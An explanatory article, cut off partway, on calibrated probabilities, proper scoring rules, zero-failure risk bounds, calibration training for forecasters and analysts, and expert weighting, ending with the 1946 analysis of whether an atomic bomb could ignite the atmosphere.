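# Calibrated Probability Estimates and Risk Bounds for Catastrophic Technology Risks

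## What calibration and a risk bound are

Probability estimates are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 80% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 80% turn out true. A risk bound is a number that a risk is argued to lie below (an upper bound) or above (a lower bound), with the confidence and assumptions stated. Engineers, physicists, epidemiologists and intelligence analysts use both to reason about events that are rare or have never happened, such as the escape of an engineered virus from a laboratory, and researchers now apply them to advanced AI. Calibration can only be checked against a track record of outcomes. Researchers can derive a bound much earlier, sometimes before the first accident, but it is less informative than a calibrated estimate.

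Most probabilities of catastrophe are subjective probabilities, meaning a person's or group's degrees of belief based on the available evidence. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, contrast these with frequentist probabilities, which are based on how often an event occurred in past observations. A subjective probability starts from a prior, the belief held before seeing the evidence, and Bayes' theorem specifies how much each new piece of evidence should change it. In most of science, the exact prior hardly matters because the data soon outweigh it. Beard and colleagues warn that the prior has a disproportionate influence on estimates for threats to civilisation, where data are sparse.

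The distinction between the two kinds is not sharp. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from records of women with the same genetic mutation, which would make it a base rate, meaning how often an event has occurred in a class of comparable cases. But someone had to choose the class, and a different class would have given a different number.

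### Calibration and resolution

Suppose a forecaster states the chance of rain on 100 days and uses only three values. The figures are invented.

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

A calibration curve plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal. This forecaster's middle point is on the diagonal, the low point is slightly above it, and the high point is well below it, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal. A flatter curve indicates overconfidence, because the forecaster's probabilities are closer to 0 and 1 than their accuracy justifies. When forecasters give ranges, overconfidence makes the ranges too narrow. For instance, their "90%" ranges might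 contain the true value only 60% of the time. Calibration training aims to reduce this gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

Real calibration curves can go wrong in other ways. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast chance was 80% to 100%, rain fell only half the time. In the bands below, the observed frequencies were 40%, 29%, 10% and, for forecasts under 20%, 7%. Rain came more often when the forecasters gave it a higher chance, so they had some skill, but they overestimated its probability across nearly the whole scale. Brier advised adjusting the scale.

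Calibration also depends on which forecasts one pools. Höltgen defines a finite set of forecasts as calibrated if the stated probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. The forecaster in the table comes close over the full 100 days, with 32 rainy days expected and 30 observed, because the errors at the two ends largely cancel. Someone who planned only around the 90% days would have expected 18 rainy days and got 14.

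A well-calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, repeats a standard example of two weathermen in a place where it rains on half of all days. One says 50% every day, and the other says 100% on days when it rains and 0% on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first is useless because he lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Masnadi-Shirazi adds that two calibrated forecasters who make full use of the same evidence must give the same forecasts. Such forecasters therefore need better evidence to gain resolution, because moving their probabilities closer to 0 and 1 without it would spoil their calibration.

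### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it does not. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives scores twice as large as the version here, which runs from 0 to 1. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, or 0.095 on the 0 to 1 scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the 0 to 1 scale.

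Brier wanted a score that nobody could improve by "playing the system", and the algebra shows why this one qualifies. Let a forecaster believe that the chance is q and state p. The score that the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Many reasonable-looking scores lack it. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would minimize the expected penalty by reporting 100%.

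The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse forecasts score lower. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which peaks at p = q. It differs greatly from the Brier score at the ends of the probability scale, where a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

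Scientists have used improper scores in practice. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) examined a gambling-style score from an international programme that tests earthquake forecasts. They found that when the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1% and the score compares each forecast with a reference model's estimate of 0.4%, a forecaster scores best by putting the chance at zero.

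Because the Brier score mixes calibration with resolution, it helps to take it apart again. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it equals uncertainty, minus resolution, plus calibration error. For the 100 days in the table:

- Uncertainty depends only on the base rate of 30%: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. Anyone who said 30% every day would get this score.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between the observed frequency in each group and the base rate: 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.30)² + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.30)² = 0.048.
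- Calibration error is the average squared distance between what the forecaster said and what happened: 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.10)² + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.70)² = 0.009.

The total is 0.210 − 0.048 + 0.009 = 0.171, the same as scoring the 100 days one by one. A forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error, a test that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses to define a "useful" forecast. This forecaster's resolution of 0.048 is well above the calibration error of 0.009, and saying 10%, 30% and 70% instead would have brought the score to 0.162. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that the same three-way split holds for strictly proper scores in general, including the logarithmic score.

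### Why rare events defeat the check

This works for rain because rain is common. If an event has a true chance of 0.1% per case, the probability of seeing none in a thousand cases is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the true chance is 0.01%, that probability is about 90%. A thousand cases without an event therefore favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1, although the two figures differ tenfold. They would be strong evidence against a forecast of 1%, under which the probability of seeing no events is about 4 in 100,000. A hundred cases would not be enough to rule out even that forecast, and a new technology rarely has a hundred comparable cases.

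The Brier score is little help here. Stating 1% when the truth is 0.1% raises the expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. Even a perfect forecaster would expect to score about 0.001 on such an event, so the tenfold exaggeration makes the score about 8% worse. Ordinary miscalibration raised the score of the forecaster in the rain table by over a hundred times as much. Nobody would notice the exaggeration in a mixed record of common and rare events.

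The Brier score penalizes understating the danger even less. Forecasting 0.01% when the true chance is 0.1% adds less than a millionth to the expected penalty. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) shows that for an event with a chance of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400, even though zero implies that the event is impossible and 1 in 400 is a fair attempt at estimating a small probability. Jewson concluded that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, which amounts to the logarithmic score.

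| True chance 0.1%; the forecaster says | Extra expected Brier penalty | Extra expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

The logarithmic score responds to ratios between probabilities, while the Brier score responds to absolute differences. A perfect forecaster would expect a logarithmic penalty of 0.0079 on this event, and forecasting 1% instead raises the expected penalty by about 85%. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) favors the logarithmic score for rare events because it is sensitive to differences near 0 and 1. Serafini and colleagues suggest that it may suit alarm systems, where an overconfident forecast can lead to deaths.

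Still, a forecast of zero receives the infinite penalty only if the event occurs. Jewson's claim that the likelihood favours 1 in 400 over zero in every sample is therefore too strong. In a sample with no events, a forecast of zero has a perfect score on either rule, and by the arithmetic above, 37% of thousand-case samples have no events. Scoring rules are limited by the information in the outcomes, and Serafini and colleagues quantified this limit for forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 cases. Both the Brier and the logarithmic score could separate the two forecasts only if more than 12 or fewer than 2 events occurred. If 0.1% were exactly right, the expected number of events would be 10, and the count would exceed 12 only about one time in five.

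Good calibration on common events does not guarantee good calibration on rare ones, so testing forecasters on common events may not show whether to trust them on rare ones. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three families of statistical model on UK wind speeds and found that none gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. More flexible models did not fix this. Penalising errors in the extremes during training improved those forecasts but made calibration worse overall. These were weather models, so the result does not directly apply to human judgement.

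### Estimates, intervals and the zero-failure bound

If outcomes cannot confirm a small probability, forecasters need to specify what kind of number they are giving. A point estimate is a single best figure. A credible interval is a range that, given the prior and the evidence, contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. An upper bound is a claim only that the risk is no higher than a given value, and a lower bound is a claim only that it is no lower.

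The most common upper bound comes from a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Now find the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. For 300 trials, the exact bound is 0.99% and the approximation is 1%. This is the zero-failure bound, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. The number of failure-free trials needed is inversely proportional to the bound, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials and a bound of one in a million takes about three million.

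Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons at a time when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. A record of 300 operations without a death is compatible with a death rate of nearly 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no deaths would occur less than 5% of the time. Turning this into a 95% probability that the rate lies below the bound requires a prior. The trials must also resemble the cases that matter, and someone must be looking for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a report of zero harms to ask how thorough the search for them was. The calculation also leaves out model error, the chance that the argument behind the number is wrong.

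A bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The zero-failure bound is 3/167, or 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and it would be odd to ignore that. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0.15% and puts a 95% chance on the rate being below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, the estimate is 0.022%, about one-eightieth of the zero-failure bound, and the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.11%.

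The 0.022% estimate also deserves some suspicion. At the old agent's rate, 167 patients would show no reaction 78% of the time, so the absence of reactions is weak evidence, yet the estimate fell to a seventh of its starting value. It fell that far mostly because the prior puts most of its weight close to zero. Winkler and colleagues tried much weaker and much stronger priors with the same mean, and the 95% point moved a good deal but never rose above 0.4%, so the comparison with 1.8% still holds.

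Their other example shows how a conservative input can lead to an underestimate of risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder she might have had affects 1 baby in 250,000. Bayes' theorem gives a chance of just under 2% that she was ill if the false-positive rate is set at its upper bound (3/13,000), but 5.3%, about three times as high, if it is set at the best estimate (1 in 14,000). *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out a related problem with multiplying several worst-case figures together, which is that the pessimism compounds beyond the 5% level stated for each one.

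### What an early bound can do

A bound on a risk can settle a decision long before a good estimate exists. Serafini and colleagues compare two forecasts by calculating an interval for the difference between them. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, they prefer the forecast favored on that side. If the interval includes zero, they collect more data or accept that the two perform alike. The same method can be applied to a risk by replacing zero with the level that would change what people do.

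If that level is the old contrast agent's 0.15%, an upper bound below it lets doctors set the worry aside, which takes about 2,000 patients without a reaction. A lower bound above it means they should act. Three reactions among the first 167 patients would be enough, because they put the 95% lower bound at about 0.5%. With no reaction in 167 patients, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.8%, so a small early sample can justify action but can't rule out the worry. The right response is then to observe more patients, about 1,800 if none of them has a reaction.

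Where there are no trials to count, a bound has to come from argument, and a lower bound is again easier to support than an upper bound. To show that a risk is at least 1%, an argument only has to describe one route to the disaster and defend a probability of 1% for that route, since other routes can only add to the total. An upper bound has to cover every route, including those nobody has thought of. The acceptable risk also falls as the harm grows. The 1% bound from three hundred clean trials may satisfy the maker of a device whose failure wastes an afternoon, but it is far too high for a technology whose failure could kill thousands.

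## Training people to give calibrated probabilities

When there are no trials to count, a bound on a risk depends on judgement, and untrained judgement tends to be overconfident. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, cite an earlier review that put the average gap between confidence and accuracy at 9 percentage points. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, name weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as groups that do much better. People in these groups find out quickly whether they were right. Intelligence analysts seldom do, so researchers have tried to teach them and others calibration directly.

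### The Good Judgment Project

The largest experiment came from a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, ran to improve intelligence analysis. Five university teams entered, and one, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed the project's training over four tournament years between 2011 and 2015.

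Each year, volunteers could forecast the answers to 100 to 150 political and economic questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to training or to a control group that got none. Volunteers who came back the next year stayed in the same group.

The training took less than an hour. By the third year, it covered ten principles under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six principles are about probability: use comparison classes, hunt for the right information, adjust forecasts as news arrives, use mathematical models, hold a post-mortem after each result, and select the right questions to answer. The last four are about politics: know the power players, know the norms of institutions, consider other perspectives, and allow for wildcards.

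A comparison class is a set of similar past cases that supplies a base rate. Suppose a country tested a missile in 8 of the past 20 quarters. A trained forecaster would start with a 40% probability of a test in the coming quarter, then adjust for the latest news.

The scores below are Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale, so lower is better.

| Year | Control group | Trained group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
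| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% (two versions of the training) |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise the gain as 6 to 11%, although their own figure for the second year is 12%. This is a decent improvement for an hour of training. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50 on this scale, so the control group in the first year did only about 0.08 better than that, and training improved the score by another 0.04.

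It is less clear which part of the training helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who ticked comparison classes made more accurate forecasts, while the four political principles taken together showed no benefit. Forecasts that came with a post-mortem were less accurate than average, probably because people hold post-mortems after getting something wrong. These are only correlations, since nobody assigned the principles at random.

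Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often. In the third year they made 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 in the control group. Chang and colleagues estimate that the extra revisions account for part of the gain in the first and third years. Without training, forecasters who returned for another year did no better than newcomers.

One reason to be cautious about these results is that the benefit of training to newcomers is less clear after the first season. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) looked only at people who were new in the second, third or fourth season, 214 of them trained and 199 untrained. The trained group's written explanations contained more statistical reasoning and more facts, but their forecasts were not reliably more accurate. Chang and colleagues also found that trained newcomers in those seasons scored 10%,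 3% and 7% better than untrained ones, but none of the differences was statistically significant. However, training had a clear effect in the first season, when everyone was new, so the later samples of newcomers may have been too small to show one.

The other reason is that forecasters chose which questions to answer and when. In a 2024 reanalysis that Mellers describes in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Hauenstein and colleagues argued that some people looked accurate because they picked easy questions and forecast late, when most of the relevant news was available. Controlling for these choices reduced the estimated benefit of training in the first two years, and in some models removed or reversed it. Chang and colleagues had compared each score with the average for the same question, which adjusts for question difficulty but less fully for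 forecast timing. From the third year on, the training included advice to pick questions where forecasters had an advantage, so better choices could also explain some of the later gains. Mellers proposes that the two sides work together to resolve the disagreement.

A separate tournament supports the finding that short training helps. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a half-hour of training and gave the rest popular articles about forecasting. Afterwards, the trained group was a little over half a standard deviation more accurate.

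### How much overconfidence the training removed

The Brier score mixes calibration with resolution, so a better score does not show that people became less overconfident. Moore and colleagues measured overconfidence directly, using nearly 495,000 forecasts that 2,860 people made in the first three years. They compared the probabilities that forecasters gave to the outcomes they considered most likely with how often those outcomes happened. They also analyzed a second random assignment, in which some forecasters worked alone and others in online teams of about 15.

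| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Moore and colleagues estimated overconfidence at about 3% across all forecasters and about 1% among those who had training and worked in teams. Forecasters with neither were overconfident by 4.3 points, compared with 0.7 points for those with both. Working in teams mostly made people more accurate, while training mostly made them less confident. Among people working alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

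About 8% of all forecasts expressed complete certainty, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Training did not remove this drop in accuracy, which appeared in all four groups and was worst for forecasts that people made soon after a question opened.

### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

The tournament training covered many skills at once. Kelly and Mandel tested a course that concentrates on calibration, Calibrated Probability Assessments, which the consultancy Hubbard Decision Research offers online and which takes three to four hours. Trainees answer general-knowledge questions. For true-or-false statements, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", they choose an answer and state their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. For quantities, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, they give a range that they are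 90% sure contains the answer.

The course builds up a four-step routine. The first step is to make an initial estimate, and for quantities the trainee starts with an extremely wide range. People who start with a narrow range usually realise they need to widen it, but they stop too soon. If trainees who start wide stop adjusting too soon, their range is too wide rather than too narrow.

The second step is the equivalent bet test. Suppose an analyst says she is 90% sure that Toronto has between 4 and 5 million people. She imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000. She can bet that the true population is in her range, or she can spin a wheel that wins 90% of the time. If she would rather spin the wheel, she believes her range has less than a 90% chance of being right, so she should widen it. If she would rather bet on her range, she should narrow it. She keeps adjusting until she has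 no preference.

For a range, the course applies the test to each end separately. The analyst asks whether she would rather bet that the population is above her lower limit of 4 million or spin a wheel that pays out 95% of the time, and then does the same for the upper limit. For a true-or-false question, if she said she was 80% confident but would rather spin a wheel that pays out 80% of the time than bet on her answer, she should lower her percentage.

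The test makes the stated probability match what the analyst believes, but it can't correct the belief. An analyst who feels far too sure about Toronto will find the games equally attractive at a range that is far too narrow.

The third step, the premortem, addresses that problem. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it for project planning. The trainee assumes the answer is wrong, explains how that could have happened, and revises the estimate. In the Toronto example, the analyst might realise that she barely knows the city, or that she was thinking of the city proper when the question was about the whole urban area.

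The last step is to make the adjustments that the feedback suggests. The course includes six tests with 200 questions in total. After each test, trainees see the correct answers and how their accuracy compares with their stated confidence. According to the course, a score below 14 on a test of 20 ranges is a sign of overconfidence, and most calibrated people get 17 to 19. Even someone whose 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated will, by chance, score outside 17 to 19 about a quarter of the time.

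### What changed for the analysts

Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took the course. Kelly and Mandel tested them about a week before the course and a few days after. Each test asked the analysts to judge 20 true-or-false statements and give 20 ranges for city populations. The two sets of questions were matched for difficulty or familiarity. The figures below for the ranges and for confidence are approximate because they are calculated from the averages and test statistics in the paper.

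| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "90%" ranges that contained the true value | about 38% | about 74% |
| Average confidence on true-or-false statements | about 70% | about 62% |
| Correct answers on true-or-false statements | 80% | 76% |

The analysts' ranges were overconfident by about 52 points before the course and by about 16 afterwards. On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were underconfident by about 10 points before the course, which increased that to about 14.

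The analysts were still overconfident on one task and had become more underconfident on the other. These errors nearly cancel when the two tasks are pooled, so the fall in average bias from 21 points of overconfidence to 1 point does not show near-perfect calibration.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general, without making them better at judging how much they knew. Better judgment should have lowered their confidence on the ranges and raised it on the true-or-false statements, but they became less confident on both. The same people should also have improved on both tasks, but those who improved more on one did not improve more on the other (the correlation in bias was −0.10).

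The content of the course fits this explanation. Trainees get far more warnings about overconfidence than about underconfidence, and in a premortem they look only for reasons why an answer might be wrong. The course would therefore make an analyst who is already too cautious even more cautious.

The study had no control group, so practice with the questions may account for some of the change. The course might still suit an organisation that needs ranges from overconfident experts, since the analysts gained about 36 points on the ranges and lost about 4 on the statements. But the organisation would first have to know whether its experts are overconfident or underconfident. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts that found underconfidence, which would make this course a poor choice for intelligence forecasting.

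### Which feedback helps

The course has many parts, and its results can't show which of them matter. Other experiments have tested feedback on its own. Outcome feedback tells people whether each answer was right. Performance feedback compares their confidence with their accuracy over many answers, for example by telling them that they were right on 65% of the answers they were 80% sure of. Environmental feedback is information about the subject itself, such as how often rain follows a drop in air pressure.

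Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, gave participants either performance feedback or environmental feedback to test whether calibration and discrimination (psychologists' term for resolution) are separate skills. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence. People can use it without learning anything about the subject, since they only need to know that they are, say, 15 points too confident. Resolution requires better evidence, which environmental feedback is meant to supply.

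Performance feedback is slow to produce because measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more answers. An app can collect those answers easily. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes the scoring behind Calibrate Your Judgment, an app developed with the funder Open Philanthropy. Users answer thousands of practice questions, get points immediately after each one, and can look up their calibration curve.

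Greenberg found that the standard scoring rules confused users. Under the logarithmic score, for example, even a correct answer never earns positive points, and one certain but wrong answer costs infinitely many. Greenberg's "Practical" rule rescales a proper score S so that a random guess earns zero and the best allowed answer earns a fixed maximum:

points = M × [S(p) − S(r)] / [S₁(m) − S₁(r)]

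p is the user's stated confidence, r is the confidence of a random guess, m is the highest confidence that the app allows, and M is the maximum number of points. S is the score for the result that occurred, right or wrong, while S₁ is the score for a right answer. For a question with two options, r is 50%. If m is 99% and M is 10 points, the rule gives the following points with the logarithmic score.

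| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +4.9 | −7.5 |
| 90% | +8.6 | −23.6 |
| 99% | +10 | −57.3 |

The rule is still proper because the terms Greenberg subtracts and divides by do not depend on the user's answer. A user who is 70% sure expects to gain about 1.2 points per question by saying 70%, and to lose about 1 point by saying 90%.

The Practical scoring rule doesn't seem to teach calibration by itself. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants said which of two urban areas had the larger population and how confident they were. One group got no feedback. A second group learned after each answer whether it was right. A third group also saw its Practical score after each answer and its overall over- or underconfidence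 at the end of each block of questions. Calibration did not improve in either feedback group. People who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking were better calibrated throughout, but they did not improve either.

Martin and Mandel note that earlier work found benefits from training with this rule, and that successful calibration training has usually involved intensive sessions with experienced instructors. The null result may also depend on the task, since they used the same kind of two-way city comparison that left Kelly and Mandel's analysts more underconfident. Their experiment would be worth repeating with ranges, because people are more overconfident when they give ranges and training would have more to correct.

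### Learning from a cautious AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint dated November 2026, reports an experiment in which people became better calibrated just by seeing an AI system's probabilities. The participants were 300 novices who judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the cells were blasts.

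The participants first judged 100 images and learned the true answer after each one. They then judged another 100, and this time they saw the prediction of an image-recognition model that was right about 94% of the time. In the last phase they worked without feedback or AI, and the analysis used their judgements of 120 images from it. The researchers split the participants into three groups of 100, which saw the same model's predictions in different forms:

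- The first group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for a model that is right 94% of the time.
- The second group saw corrected probabilities that matched the model's accuracy. These were above 90% or below 10% for more than four-fifths of the images.
- The third group saw only the labels "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the first group became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The square root of this error gives the typical gap, which shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. The other two groups' calibration did not change. All three groups became about 3 percentage points more accurate at telling the cells apart, with no clear difference between the groups.

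The participants in the first group picked up the model's general caution. They gave fewer extreme probabilities but did not learn which cells deserved more doubt. Kelly and Mandel found much the same with their analysts, who became less confident overall, which helped wherever they had been overconfident. A cautious display would presumably harm people who were already underconfident, though the experiment did not test that. The experiment also covered a single session with one model, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts.

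### Weighting experts instead of training them

If training mostly shifts people's confidence up or down, an alternative is to skip it, measure each expert's calibration, and give more weight to the judgments of those who are better calibrated. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out a procedure for this in 1991. Risk analysts call it the classical model and have applied it to hazards such as volcanic eruptions.

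The analyst asks the experts about the unknown quantities under study and also asks them "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle, and a high value, which the expert judges to have a 5%, 50%, and 95% chance of being above the true value. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many seed questions, 5% of the true values should fall in a calibrated expert's lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest.

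The calibration score measures how far the expert's record departs from this pattern. Let pᵢ be the expected share in bin i and sᵢ the observed share. The discrepancy is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

For N seed questions, the analyst compares 2N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Here are two invented experts with 20 seed questions each.

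| | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Highest bin | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pattern | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

Anna's 90% ranges contain the true value 15 times out of 20, about as often as the Canadian analysts' ranges did after their course. Ben's contain it 8 times out of 20, close to the analysts' rate before the course.

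An expert could get a good calibration score with uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for the unknown quantities. Information scores usually differ by a factor of a few, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands, as they do here, so Ben could not make up for his poor calibration by giving narrower ranges.

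Unlike training, this method has the advantage of not requiring anyone to change how they think. But it assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions that matter, and 20 seed questions are weak evidence for such unequal weights. It also doesn't help if every expert on the panel is like Ben.

### Transfer to events below 1%

None of these experiments tested trained people on events with a chance below 1%. IARPA's question writers avoided events they considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because they thought those forecasts would be too easy. The Canadian analysts gave 90% ranges and judged true-or-false statements, and half of the blood cells in the AI experiment were blasts. An app that caps confidence at 99% would not let users practise giving probabilities below 1%. The classical model, as described here, does not test experts beyond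 their 5% and 95% points.

There is little reason to assume the skill carries over to other kinds of question. Moore and colleagues note that the benefits of earlier calibration training faded with time and did not extend far beyond the material people had practised on. The Canadian analysts' improvement on one type of question did not carry over to another, even though both were about city populations.

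The nearest thing to a test is the set of tournament forecasts made with complete certainty. These forecasts in effect gave every other outcome a probability of zero, and one of those outcomes happened 16% of the time. IARPA chose the questions because they were hard to predict, so the figure is weak evidence about events that really are rare. But it does show that trained forecasters whose average overconfidence is around 1% can still be badly wrong at the ends of the scale.

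A general drop in confidence also has a much larger proportional effect on small probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes people's errors on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)) and zero stands for 50%. Suppose training moves all of a person's estimates a tenth of the way towards zero on this scale. An estimate of 80% falls only to 78%, but a 0.1% estimate of the risk of a catastrophe doubles to 0.2%. This would improve the estimates of someone who understates small risks, but it would make accurate estimates wrong.

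To find out which of these happens, researchers would need many rare events with known outcomes. The tournament data that Moore and colleagues analysed contain 344 questions from three years. Even if forecasters had given each event a 0.1% chance and none had happened, the zero-failure bound on the true rate would be 0.9%, almost nine times the forecast.

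## Bounding the danger of physics experiments and of natural extinction

Trained forecasters can't build a track record on events that would end human life, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts. But physicists had to judge such a risk before they tested the first atomic bomb, and again before two particle colliders started up. They relied on calculation and on natural events that resembled the experiment closely enough to count as trials. Researchers have since used humanity's survival similarly to bound the chance that natural causes will drive it extinct.

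### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei and briefly heats the surrounding air to millions of degrees. Light nuclei can fuse if they are hot enough, which releases more energy. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might start fusion among the nitrogen nuclei in the air, which would heat the air nearby and spread the reaction around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's plutonium work in Chicago. They concluded that the problem needed further experiments. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, thought a chain reaction very unlikely.

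Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report in 1946, a year after the first test. Fusion can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The region gains energy when pairs of nitrogen nuclei fuse. It loses energy when hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. The reaction dies out if this factor is above 1.

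Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In the most extreme version, two nuclei fuse whenever they touch, and each fusion yields 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most the reaction could pass on. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor, which is the ratio of losses to gains, shrank as the air got hotter and fell below 3 at around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

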